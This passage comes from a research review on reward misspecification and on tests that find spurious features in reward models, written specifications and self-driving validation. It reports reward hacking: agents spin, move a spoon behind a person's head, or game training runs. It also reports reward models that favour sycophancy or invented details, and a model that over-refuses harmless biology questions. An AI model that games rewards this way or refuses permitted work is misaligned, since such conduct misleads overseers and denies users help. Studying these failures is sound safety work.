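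By this definition, Alice's reward for price and stops is overfitted to her first two searches, and a search with a cheap red-eye would expose it. Overfitting to an algorithm is harder for He and Dragan's program to catch, because the program changes only the environment and assumes a planner that maximises whatever reward it receives. Exposing a reward that favours endless drinking requires no new environment, because a well-trained agent would reveal the mistake in the original grid. Booth and colleagues regard their findings as support for tools like He and Dragan's, but such a tool would have to vary the learner as well as the environment to catch the errors that most of their experts made.

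### Noticing what is wrong

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST, their method of generating imagined behaviour for a person to label, with simulated raters. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced these with paid contractors. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge or, in another version, without touching two red blocks. The work went as follows:

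1. Twenty contractors explored the arena for a total of 160 hours, and a neural network learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see after any series of actions.
2. The network generated 500 clips of random behaviour. One contractor spent eight hours drawing a curve for each clip to show how good every moment was.
3. A reward model learned from these curves. The program then searched for 200 new clips, 100 to which the model gave a very high reward and 100 to which it gave a very low one.
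4. A contractor spent two hours drawing curves for the new clips, and the reward model learned from those as well.

In the arena with the open edge, the finished agent ate two of the three apples on average. The whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts than ordinary reinforcement learning, and contractors committed most of those acts while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained an unsafe act and repeated the process, the agent was about as safe in use as before. People could evidently label danger in scenes the network generated even when its training data contained no falls.

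However, their instructions told them to draw a negative reward near an edge or a red block, so the study shows only that people can recognise a known hazard in generated video. It does not test whether they would think of a hazard they had not been told about. It also does not show how much the search contributed, because none of the four agents that Rahtz and colleagues compared with theirs learned from 200 more random clips in place of the 200 chosen ones.

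A language model can suggest a consideration that nobody has listed. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, used models to interview people about what they wanted, with open questions or invented edge cases. For Alice, such a case might be a much cheaper flight that leaves at one in the morning. The model could generate this case even if her assistant had no record of which flights are red-eyes, because its training text contains many complaints about them.

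In preregistered experiments, these interviews often drew out more informative answers than having people write instructions unprompted or label examples. Of these methods, labelling ready-made examples is the closest to passive data collection. People also reported that the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't anticipated.

This is the most direct evidence from people that generated cases can reveal an overlooked feature. But a consideration can be new to someone without mattering much, and a report of surprise doesn't show how much an agent's behaviour would have changed. Some of the advantage may also come from the form of the answer rather than the choice of case, since a person can mention anything in reply to an open question, while a label only sorts one example. And a question in words can cover only behaviour that the model describes. Few people or models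 would have asked about a car that parks on the highway ramp to keep the average speed high, as happened in one of Pan and colleagues' simulations.

### Language models as designers

In automated reward design, a language model writes, tests and revises the reward in place of a human designer. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that examines behaviour more closely than most. It splits a written instruction into subtasks, writes four or eight reward programs, and trains an agent on each program. A vision-language model then uses videos of the agents to score every subtask and describe what went wrong. The system keeps the best reward and revises it, running five rounds in total.

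In one task, a humanoid robot had to walk up behind a package and push it to a target. In early rounds, it reached the target by leaning on the package with its torso. The model detected that the hands were barely touching the package and added a term that rewarded forward motion only while both hands were in contact. Over the rounds, a score for how well the behaviour matched the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68. An automated designer can therefore find and add a missing feature, as long as the fault shows up in the videos.

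Across four humanoid tasks, this score averaged 0.70. Rewards from Eureka, an earlier system that revises rewards using numerical statistics without watching the agent, averaged 0.47, and the human-written rewards supplied with the benchmark averaged 0.25. Eureka's agents completed the tasks slightly more often, sometimes by throwing the package. The scores warrant some caution because another vision-language model assigned them. The comparison also puts the human designers at a disadvantage. The benchmark came without instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own for the humanoid tasks, and the designers had never seen the text their agents were supposed to follow.

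The system still has the same blind spot as unassisted design. It trains and films each agent in one simulated environment, then uses the films to revise the reward. The simulator may vary the starting positions between episodes, but the system doesn't choose them to expose flaws in the reward. For example, a reward for delivering packages may work on an empty floor, but the system would never test it with a person in the way.

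The same holds for the wider field. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published systems on 21 tasks, each with one fixed specification of the environment. It also tests 30 possible improvements, such as a longer memory of earlier attempts or a larger pool of surviving rewards. Only four clearly helped, and none of the 30 involved showing the designer a new environment. One of the systems, DrEureka, does vary the simulator's physics, but only after choosing a reward, to train a more robust agent. It stays within the range where the agent still succeeds, whereas a search for edge cases would look outside that range.

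Extra rounds of revision do not substitute for new environments. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measures the distance between generated rewards and the benchmark's own reward on ten robot-arm tasks. A distance of 0 means both rewards lead to the same best behaviour, and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. For four systems, the distance was about 0.2 to 0.3. Over five rounds, the average distance did not fall for any of them and rose by up to 0.06. Later rounds mostly adjusted the rewards' coefficients.

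A benchmark's reward is not the true reward, so a revised reward that moves away from it isn't necessarily worse. In two tasks where a humanoid had to walk or crawl, nine trained agents earned more than 75% of the available benchmark reward, but the human raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped backwards earned about as much. The distance between the two rewards is also measured only in situations that a competent agent gets into, so it can't show whether revision makes a reward better or worse in rare situations.

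Automated designers nevertheless have most of what a search for disagreement requires, namely several candidate rewards and an agent trained on each. A typical run in this comparison trains 40 agents. Testing them all in 64 new environments would take 2,560 short trials and no further training, far fewer than the number of planning problems solved to produce one of He and Dragan's proposals. The results would be hard to interpret, however, because an agent that fails in an unfamiliar environment may have a bad reward or may never have learned how to act there.

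### Rewards without an environment

Two proposals from 2026 try to get the reward right before any agent runs. The method in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) begins with a conversation between two language models, one playing a person with a stake in the task and the other a facilitator. They agree on a few features, each with a short program to compute it and a guess at its range. For a policy on pandemic lockdowns, the features might be the share of people in critical condition, the strictness of the rules and the remaining hospital capacity.

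The system then invents trajectories by drawing a random value for each feature. It asks for a comparison between two of them, such as few critical cases under a long strict lockdown against more cases under looser rules. To choose the pair, it looks at every set of weights w that fits the answers so far and finds the lowest and highest values of

w · (Φ₁ − Φ₂)

where Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the two lists of feature values. If the lowest value is negative and the highest positive, some candidate rewards prefer the first trajectory and others prefer the second, and the pair's score is the distance between the two values. If both have the same sign, all the candidates agree and the pair scores zero. This version assumes answers without mistakes, and another version allows for noise. The reasoning is the same as for Alice's $6 red-eye and $8 daytime flight, except that no such flights need to exist. To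 keep the questions manageable, the two trajectories differ in at most two features.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on three of Pan and colleagues' simulators, for pandemic policy, insulin dosing and traffic. They scored each reward by how closely its ranking of 500 real trajectories matched the true reward's ranking, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. In one test, a language model answered the comparisons using the kind of description a careful person might write. For one insulin objective, the reward learned from those answers scored 0.85, compared with 0.27 for a reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description. For one traffic objective, the learned reward scored close to zero and the directly written one scored 0.27.

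With a simulated rater, the system also learned at least as much per answer from invented pairs as two other methods did from random pairs of real trajectories. Choosing questions instead of relying on passive data may not be the only reason, because the methods differed in other ways. The other two had to train a neural network, while the new one only had to fit weights to a handful of well-designed features. It did much worse when it invented trajectories from the simulator's raw readings instead, so the features account for a good part of its success. The simulated rater may also have helped, because it judged invented trajectories using a stand-in for the true reward that the researchers had fitted to the same 500 trajectories they later used for the test.

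No person has yet answered these questions, and people may not be able to make sense of them, since many of the invented trajectories are physically impossible. The tests with a simulated rater used 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons per reward, which would be a lot of work for a person.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) starts from the designer's objectives. The designer lists what she wants and asks why each item matters until she reaches something she values for its own sake. "Avoid tolls" becomes "minimise cost", and "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". She then finds something measurable for each, such as dollars or seconds, and draws a graph of which measurements cause which others. An algorithm picks the cheapest set that covers all the measurements she cares about. A measurement is covered if it is in the set or if everything that directly causes it is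 covered. Finally, she compares invented trajectories, and each answer rules out a large part of the remaining possible weights on the features. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of features.

Asking why could well bring out a forgotten objective, and it takes far fewer resources than a simulator. But Shi and Knox report no experiments, and some steps look fragile. Their method for fitting weights can't recover from a wrong answer, and neither can the simple halving of Alice's penalty range. The measurements can also miss what they stand for. Shi and Knox give peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) as an example measurement for collisions, but a car slowly scraping along a parked one would barely register on either.

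Neither proposal checks what an agent would do with the finished reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judge a reward by how it ranks recorded trajectories, and explain that training agents in these simulators takes too much computation. A reward can rank 500 recorded trajectories correctly and still give its highest score to an unrecorded one, such as the car that stops on the ramp. To find that trajectory, someone has to let an agent maximise the reward in an environment where stopping earns a high reward.

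## Tests for spurious features in reward models and written specifications

An automated designer writes its reward as a program that people can read, but a reward model learns from comparisons between attempts, and nobody chooses its features or can read off its weights afterwards. The usual check is to hold back some comparisons during training and count how often the reward model ranks them correctly. Those comparisons come from the same source as the training data, so a spurious feature that accompanies good behaviour in the training data will also accompany it in the held-back comparisons.

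### High accuracy and failed tasks

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured how badly an agent can behave when trained on a reward model that predicts preferences accurately. They used simulated tasks with a known true reward, including an arm that reaches for a target and robots that feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch. To get attempts of different quality, they varied how often a trained agent acted at random, from never to always. They ranked pairs of attempts by the true reward, trained a neural network on the rankings, and then trained a new agent to maximise the network's output.

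| Task | Held-out comparisons ranked correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards gave the failing agents higher scores than the successful ones. In the feeding task, the agent trained on the learned reward scored 277 on that reward, while the agent trained on the true reward scored 124 on it. The training algorithm had therefore optimized the learned rewards successfully, and the agents failed because those rewards were wrong.

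In nearly all the feeding attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. As it got closer, both the distance between spoon and mouth and the signed difference between their positions fell. The signed difference keeps falling below zero if the spoon goes past the mouth. The network learned to reward a low signed difference, so although it could still distinguish feeding from spilling, it gave its highest scores to a spoon moving behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast rotation was correlated with slightly higher reward in the data, and the agent learned to fold its arm and spin.

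Researchers call it causal confusion when a model relies on something that accompanies the outcome instead of what determines it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it "reward confusion" when the model is learning a reward. These agents successfully maximised a wrong reward, unlike the mouse that ran to the corner of its maze, which had learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

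### Why more comparisons of the same kind may not help

Tien and colleagues repeated the experiment with 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. Between the smallest and largest sets, the success rate rose from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1% in itch scratching. Feeding improved much more, from 6% to 60%, but still failed 40% of the time with the largest set.

The data is less varied than the number of comparisons suggests. The largest set contains every possible pair of 324 attempts and the smallest every possible pair of 40, so the largest has 67 times as many comparisons but only about eight times as many attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 took the spoon behind the head, a set of 324 would have a 28% chance of including one, and the 60 separate attempts in the test set would have a 6% chance.

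Training an agent then moves it away from the data and toward the situations that earn the most reward, which are often ones where the network has little data to base its estimates on. Tien and colleagues compared a small and a larger reward network with the true reward, using a distance on which unrelated rewards score about 0.7. On the situations in the training data, the larger network was slightly closer to the true reward (0.21 against 0.23). On the situations the trained agents visited, it was further away (0.71 against 0.60), which made it about as informative as an unrelated reward. When the simulated person's answers contained errors, a model with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%.

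Better features helped in some cases. Removing irrelevant measurements improved results on the reaching task almost in proportion to the number removed. It did not help on the feeding task, where the true reward also used the misleading measurement, but in a different form. Results on the itch-scratching task improved sharply once the researchers added an indicator for a completed scratch, although the network already had all the information needed to compute it. In HalfCheetah, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was roughly correct with the two larger sets.

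A failure can reach the training data without correcting the reward, so showing failures to a designer may not be enough. In each of 50 rounds of a preliminary test, the researchers took ten attempts by the latest agent, compared them with each other and with the old attempts, and continued training both the reward model and the agent. The agent still performed poorly, even though the comparisons now included its own failures, correctly labelled. The researchers did not select the attempts for their ability to distinguish between rival rewards.

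### Producing candidates that disagree

To choose an informative comparison, a program needs several reward models that fit the data but differ elsewhere. Training normally produces just one. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) produces several classifiers by giving a single network several output heads. Training makes every head answer correctly on the labelled examples. On a separate set of unlabelled examples, it makes the heads' answers as unrelated as possible by reducing their mutual information, a measure of how much one answer reveals about another. A person then labels a few examples on which the heads differ, and the program keeps the head that gets them right.

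In the example of boxes for toys, every labelled box was either large and red or small and blue. Each head predicts whether a box is suitable, and the unlabelled pictures show all four combinations of size and colour equally often. If both heads rely on colour, their predictions always match and share 1 bit of information. If one relies on colour and the other on size, their predictions are independent and share 0 bits. Training to reduce shared information therefore pushes the heads towards different features, and one label on a large blue box determines which head to keep.

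The method works only if the unlabelled pictures include unusual combinations of size and colour. If they too showed only large red and small blue boxes, any two heads that fitted the labels would agree on every picture, and training could not make them disagree. A program that generates environments can easily supply the unusual combinations, so the two techniques work well together.

### When every candidate makes the same mistake

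A more common source of candidates is an ensemble of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. ReQueST used an ensemble to choose which imagined behaviour to show a person. But the training does not push the members to differ, so they may all learn the same spurious feature.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied this in language models. A reward model scores a language model's answers to prompts, and training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. The researchers found that reward models trained on the same data differed, since answers optimised for one did not necessarily score better on another. An ensemble of reward models led to better results than a single one. It worked better still when its members were pretrained separately, pretraining being the long first stage of learning from general text,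 than when they differed only in the random seed of the final stage. Some faults survived even then, because every member made similar errors.

An error that reward models share is hard to detect by comparing their scores. Suppose ten models share an error of about 3 points on an answer, and each adds an independent error of about 1 point. Averaging their scores leaves a typical error of √(3² + 1²/10), or 3.02 points, but the scores differ from one another by only about 1 point. A program that used this spread to measure its uncertainty would underestimate the error threefold and would be unlikely to show the answer to a person. Adding more models can't fix this form of the missing-hypothesis problem. *UMM-RM* (2025) briefly reviews later ensemble work and notes its emphasis on diversity in the reward signals themselves.

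### Pairs of answers that differ in one feature

For a language model, the environment is a prompt and the behaviour is an answer. An edge case is a prompt with two answers where the reward model scores the worse one higher. The most direct way to test a suspected feature is with a counterfactual pair, which is two answers to the same prompt that differ only in that feature. If the reward is linear, the difference in score depends only on that feature's weight. A neural network has no fixed weight for each feature, so the result holds only for that prompt, and researchers therefore average over many prompts.

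In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how four reward models respond to length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to strengthen one of these features, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers paired the two rewrites, so any side effect of rewriting should appear in both. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority judgement with the reward models' choices.

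The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. A strong preference is a fault only if the designer doesn't share it, so interpreting the models' choices requires human judgements. The models chose the formatted answer 89.5% of the time, but people usually chose it too, and disagreement on formatting was only about 15%. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness.

The researchers then used the pairs to correct the models. They took training comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the losing answer, and trained the models to keep preferring the winner. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. With 100 pairs per feature, increases that small could be partly chance. Another plausible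 cause is that the feature appears only in the losing answer in every added comparison, which creates a new misleading correlation in the opposite direction. The reward models had not favoured formatting or sycophancy more than people did, so training against those features could only move the models further from human judgement.

### Searching for faults nobody has listed

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features in advance, but any such list leaves out some faults. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured five strong reward models and found that known problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted. They also found new problems involving answer order and the style of particular language models. Searching for such faults automatically requires a way to propose features as well as test them.

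Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, built such a search around a language model:

1. The language model sees several answers to a prompt with their rewards, and proposes features that might explain the higher scores.
2. Another model rewrites answers to make counterfactual pairs for each proposal.
3. The program measures how much the feature raises the reward, and how often a separate language model, acting as judge, prefers the answer that has it.
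4. It keeps the proposals that best combine a high reward with a low opinion from the judge, asks for variations on them, and repeats the process.

A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average reward while the judge prefers answers without it. The researchers ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B, which led a major reward-model benchmark at the time, using prompts on 20 topics. They found 17 candidate biases in seven of the topics, and ten of these still met both conditions on prompts the search had not used.

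The oddest bias was a preference for triple spaces between words. The search started with spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward by 0.40, and moved to doubled words, which lowered it by 0.76. Neither was a bias. Extra spacing came next and raised the reward by 0.91. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41, although the judge preferred them only 3% of the time. Another candidate, an unsourced quotation from an official, led the researchers to test invented details about fictitious events directly. These raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred them in only 16% of pairs. This is a more serious fault than odd spacing because a language model can easily learn to invent details.

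Wang and colleagues tested whether searching in several rounds helps. They compared a five-round search, a three-round search and a flat search in which all proposals were made at once, keeping the total number of proposals the same. The five-round search appeared best and the flat one worst, but the evidence for this ordering is weak because each search ran only once and only six topics produced results to compare.

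They also planted biases to test whether the proposal step would detect them. They altered a reward model's scores to favour or penalise answers that opened with a word like "Sure", contained section headings, or contained lists. The language model could propose the right feature even when random noise largely hid its effect on the scores. The number of sampled answers with the feature mattered more, and the model did best when many answers had it and many didn't. Each setting had only ten trials, so even eight successes would be compatible with a true rate from 49% to 94%. The pattern is still what one would expect, because the first step of the search looks at answers as they come and so has the weakness of passive data collection. Later rounds can reach features that no sampled answer contained.

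The search also depends on its judge. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three language models used as evaluators chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A search that used such a judge would miss sycophancy. A real bias, such as one involving triple spaces, may also never matter if the language model being trained hardly ever writes that way. Only a training run can show whether it does.

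In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) applied a similar search to the judges. They added known biases to wrong answers, asked the judge to explain its mistakes, and had a larger model look for new biases in the explanations. The search produced between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven fairly small language models, and the resulting pairs raised error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points. Within one family of models, the count fell from 48 to 27 to 19 as model size increased. However, the search accepted any bias that increased the error rate at all. If rewriting moved that rate up or down at random, about half of the harmless candidates would pass. Wang and colleagues tested for statistical significance and corrected for the number of candidates, which is a major reason their list is so short.

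### Targeted and ordinary data compared

Finding a fault is useful only if it leads to a better reward. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared data aimed at discovered faults with the same amount of ordinary data, a comparison that most of this work leaves out.

One program explains in words why a reward model scored one of two answers higher. To test an explanation, a language model adds the named behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is correct, the first edit should raise the reward and the second should lower it. Its developers trained the explaining model on the outcomes of these tests. For one reward model, 48% of the trained model's explanations passed both tests, compared with 36% for GPT-4o without such training and 21% for a method limited to a fixed list of features.

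The program examined 50 pairs of answers and identified six suspect patterns, including padding, prestigious wording and spurious precision about uncertainty. The researchers added such patterns to losing answers and continued training three reward models on the modified data. A control group received an equal amount of general preference data. The table gives percent accuracy on two benchmarks that test resistance to superficial features.

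| Reward model | RewardHackBench: before | Ordinary data | Targeted data | JudgeBiasBench: before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

Targeted data did better than ordinary data in all six comparisons. On RewardHackBench, though, ordinary data alone produced 60–71% of the improvement, so without this control the search's contribution would have appeared more than twice as large as it was. Targeted data added 4 to 5 points on JudgeBiasBench for the two weaker models, but less than half a point on either benchmark for the strongest. These are single scores without error margins, and the benchmarks test the same general kind of fault that the program looked for.

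### Letting the reward model guide the search

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) generates examples directly, without first describing a fault in words as the searches above do. The method starts with a language model that writes good answers. At each step, it picks one of the model's most likely next words that lowers the reward while keeping the text natural. The result should be a good answer with a low score. To find bad answers with high scores, the method uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and picks words that raise the reward.

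A rewritten good answer counts as a failure if it scores below the original bad one, and a rewritten bad answer counts as a failure if it scores above the original good one. The researchers compared their guided search with random changes to the text and with a language model that altered listed attributes. Their method was better at finding good answers with low scores, but the simpler methods did about as well at finding bad answers with high scores, which are the mistakes that reward a language model for bad behaviour.

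Pathmanathan and Huang selected the 5% of comparisons that the reward model ranked most confidently, searched for failures close to those comparisons, and added the failures to the training data. This enlarged the two training sets by about 10%. They then tested the reward models on answers with added verbosity, capital letters, repetition or misspellings. In the 2026 conference version, they report an average robustness gain of 35–45%, although results for capital letters were slightly worse. Accuracy on unaltered answers fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other.

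The search uses only one candidate reward and assumes that an answer from the good language model is still good after the reward model has steered it. If the steering has spoiled the answer, the low score is correct, and training on the pair introduces an error into the reward model. The researchers had two other language models check the answers as part of their evaluation, but used the examples for training without new human labels. They suggest collecting such labels in practice. They also note that their method finds failures without explaining them.

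### Mining the data that already exists

All of these methods create new answers, but it is also possible to look for misleading patterns in an existing dataset. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose patterns as short true-or-false programs, such as one that checks whether an answer exceeds a certain length. It runs each program on the whole dataset and keeps the patterns that correlate with a particular label, if the correlation also appears in a separate part of the data.

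They applied the method to RewardBench 2, a set of preference comparisons in six categories. In the safety category, apologetic refusals almost perfectly predicted which answer was preferred. The odds of being preferred were 161 times as high for answers with an apologetic refusal as for answers without one. In another category, length and formatting distinguished the rejected answers. In the category for following precise instructions, none of the 95 proposed patterns held up under testing. The method needs no reward model, so a designer can use it before training one to find which part of the data to repair.

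However, a pattern in the data is not always a fault in the model. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on text classifiers by removing a pattern from an example and checking whether the prediction changed. Of ten patterns found in one dataset, the classifier BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of its label by ten, yet neither classifier relied on it. In reviews labelled positive or negative, words of praise and blame correlated with the labels, as they should, and the test found no misuse. The apologetic refusals may be similar, since safety comparisons are often meant to reward refusing. Ravuru and Srivastava had no target model to test on RewardBench 2, so this remains untested.

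*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* allows a direct comparison between mining training data and testing counterfactual pairs. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers was formatted as a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%, barely above chance. Someone mining this data would have investigated formatting first and might have ignored jargon. The counterfactual pairs gave the opposite order, with the lowest disagreement on formatting and more than 50% on jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues observe that a reward model can turn a slight imbalance in its data into a strong preference. Mining would also have missed the triple spaces unless they occurred in the data.

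### Stress tests of written specifications

Developers of language models also describe how a model should behave in a written document called a specification. Other language models often grade answers against it during training, so it helps determine the reward. A specification can leave out a consideration, just as a list of weights can, and two of its rules can conflict in a case its authors did not anticipate.

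Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, searched for such cases on a large scale. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "business optimization" and "task adherence", and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. They also added versions of each request in which the user clearly favored one of the values. This produced over 410,000 scenarios, and they identified about 300,000 of them as distinct.

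Twelve leading models of the time answered the requests. A language model then scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly the answer favoured each of the scenario's two values. The disagreement score was the standard deviation of these scores across the models, using whichever value gave the larger deviation. A disagreement score of at least 1.5 counted as high, and more than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement among most of the models.

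The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, using three language models as judges and taking the majority verdict. They were most interested in scenarios where the judges flagged all five answers as non-compliant or unclear, because this suggests the specification may leave no acceptable answer.

| Scenarios | All five answers flagged |
|---|---|
| Random sample of all scenarios | 1.1% |
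| High disagreement among the twelve models | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 5.1% |
| Lowest disagreement, within the OpenAI set | 0.7% |
| Highest disagreement, within the OpenAI set | 9.7% |

The researchers summarise this as a 5- to 13-fold increase. The lower figure compares the OpenAI disagreements with a random sample, and the higher one compares the highest and lowest levels of disagreement. Both support using disagreement to choose which scenarios a person should read. However, most scenarios at the highest level of disagreement did not have all five answers flagged. Every scenario in the random sample was also written to force a conflict, so the sample does not represent ordinary use, and how often such conflicts come up in real conversations remains unknown.

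Some of the flagged scenarios revealed contradictions in the specification. It required models to assume good intentions and also to avoid providing dangerous information, so for some requests with both a legitimate and a harmful use, helping broke the second rule and refusing broke the first. Pairs of judges agreed on 68–77% of answers, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. The researchers traced most of the disagreements to different readings of the specification, so a flag may mean that a rule is unclear rather than that an answer broke it.

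### What disagreement between trained models can mean

He and Dragan's candidate rewards disagree only where the designer's work doesn't determine the answer, and the program can trace each disagreement to particular weights. Trained language models can disagree for many other reasons, including differences in size, training data, developer and capability, and most of the twelve did not share a specification. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Opus refused harmless biology questions that Claude 4 Sonnet answered, mainly because Opus had an extra safety filter. That disagreement reveals a fault in the filter, not an ambiguity in a written rule. Limiting the comparison to models trained on the same specification removes some of these causes, and it raised the share of scenarios with all five answers flagged from 3.6% to 5.1%.

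Models may also differ because a specification allows them to. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested safer alternatives and others offered none, but the judges passed every answer. This is a gap in the specification only if its writers care about the difference, and a program can't infer that from the models.

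On the other hand, language models can disagree about features that nobody has listed. Their training gives them some grasp of considerations that a specification omits, so their disagreement can point to one that its writers overlooked. He and Dragan's candidates can reveal an overlooked feature only if someone has already listed it.

As in an ensemble, agreement among models does not guarantee that they follow the specification. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers judged that the refusals broke the specification's rules about presenting any point of view and conflicted with its example about a tobacco company. The specification's writers can decide whether the models or the rules should change, but a search limited to disagreements would have missed this case.

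## Evidence from road testing and large training runs

Developers of self-driving cars have long dealt with failures that happen too rarely to wait for. Developers of language-model agents now face a related problem, because agents in large training runs find ways to score well without doing the task. Both groups' tests are far larger than the studies of people and simulated designers, but few of their results come from controlled comparisons.

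### Waiting for deaths on the road

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel in ordinary traffic to demonstrate their safety. Driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. This is the same calculation that gave 30,000 random environments for a fault in one out of 10,000. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing the same for injuries or crashes takes fewer miles because they are more common.

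| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

All the figures assume 95% confidence, and those in the bottom row also give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

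Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. Feedbagel's *Waymo Introduces World Model* quotes an announcement from Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, saying it had driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles by February 2026. According to the table, that distance is enough to detect a 20% improvement in injuries or crashes, provided that the human rate comes from similar roads. It is far too short to detect the same improvement in deaths, because human drivers would have had only about two over that distance.

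Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes that testing for fatal crashes takes billions of miles. Using a different criterion, "Vision Zero", Young calculated that a few million miles would usually be enough to test a fleet. Sweden was the exception at 1.9 billion miles, because conventional cars there already have so few fatal crashes.

Another objection is that developers already know something about a car before they put it on the road. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety, suggests asking how much the driving adds to their existing confidence. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a car has half the human death rate, and otherwise expects it to have twice the human rate. Fifty million miles without a death would raise that confidence to about 95%. This is a modest gain for so much driving, and most of the confidence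 still has to come from work done beforehand.

Mileage has a further weakness for a designer who changes the reward after a crash, because all the earlier miles were driven under a different reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* notes a similar criticism of an official Californian measure, the distance driven between occasions when the software or a safety driver ends autonomous mode. The measure ignores which software release the car was running.

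### Making dangerous moments more frequent

Feng, Sun and colleagues showed in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023) how to estimate a crash rate with far fewer tests. In their simulations, the cars around the test car usually drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in, much more often than a human driver would.

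Counting the resulting crashes directly would make the test car look far too dangerous. Feng and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, which weights each crash by how common its circumstances are in ordinary traffic:

crash rate ≈ average over all tests of [crash · P(x) / q(x)]

Here x is everything the other cars did in a test, and "crash" is 1 if the test car crashed and 0 otherwise. P(x) is the probability of x in ordinary traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the adversarial traffic. If a certain cut-in happens once in 10,000 tests in ordinary traffic and once in ten in the adversarial traffic, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash.

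Training such a network is hard because nearly every moment of driving is uneventful and provides no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore trained it only on the moments when a crash was possible within about a second. In a preliminary task, where the network was trained to make the test car crash as often as possible, they discarded 99.3% of the time steps. The same algorithm made no progress when trained on all of them.

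The speed-up is the ratio of the number of tests needed in ordinary traffic to the number needed in adversarial traffic to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence. In ordinary traffic, this requires about 30 crashes. In 400-metre tests on a simulated two-lane highway, ordinary traffic needed 190 million tests and adversarial traffic needed 91,000 on average, a speed-up of about 2,100. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the adversarial traffic, but their unequal weights in the estimate made each one less informative than an ordinary crash. For simulated trips of 25 km, the speed-up was about 940.

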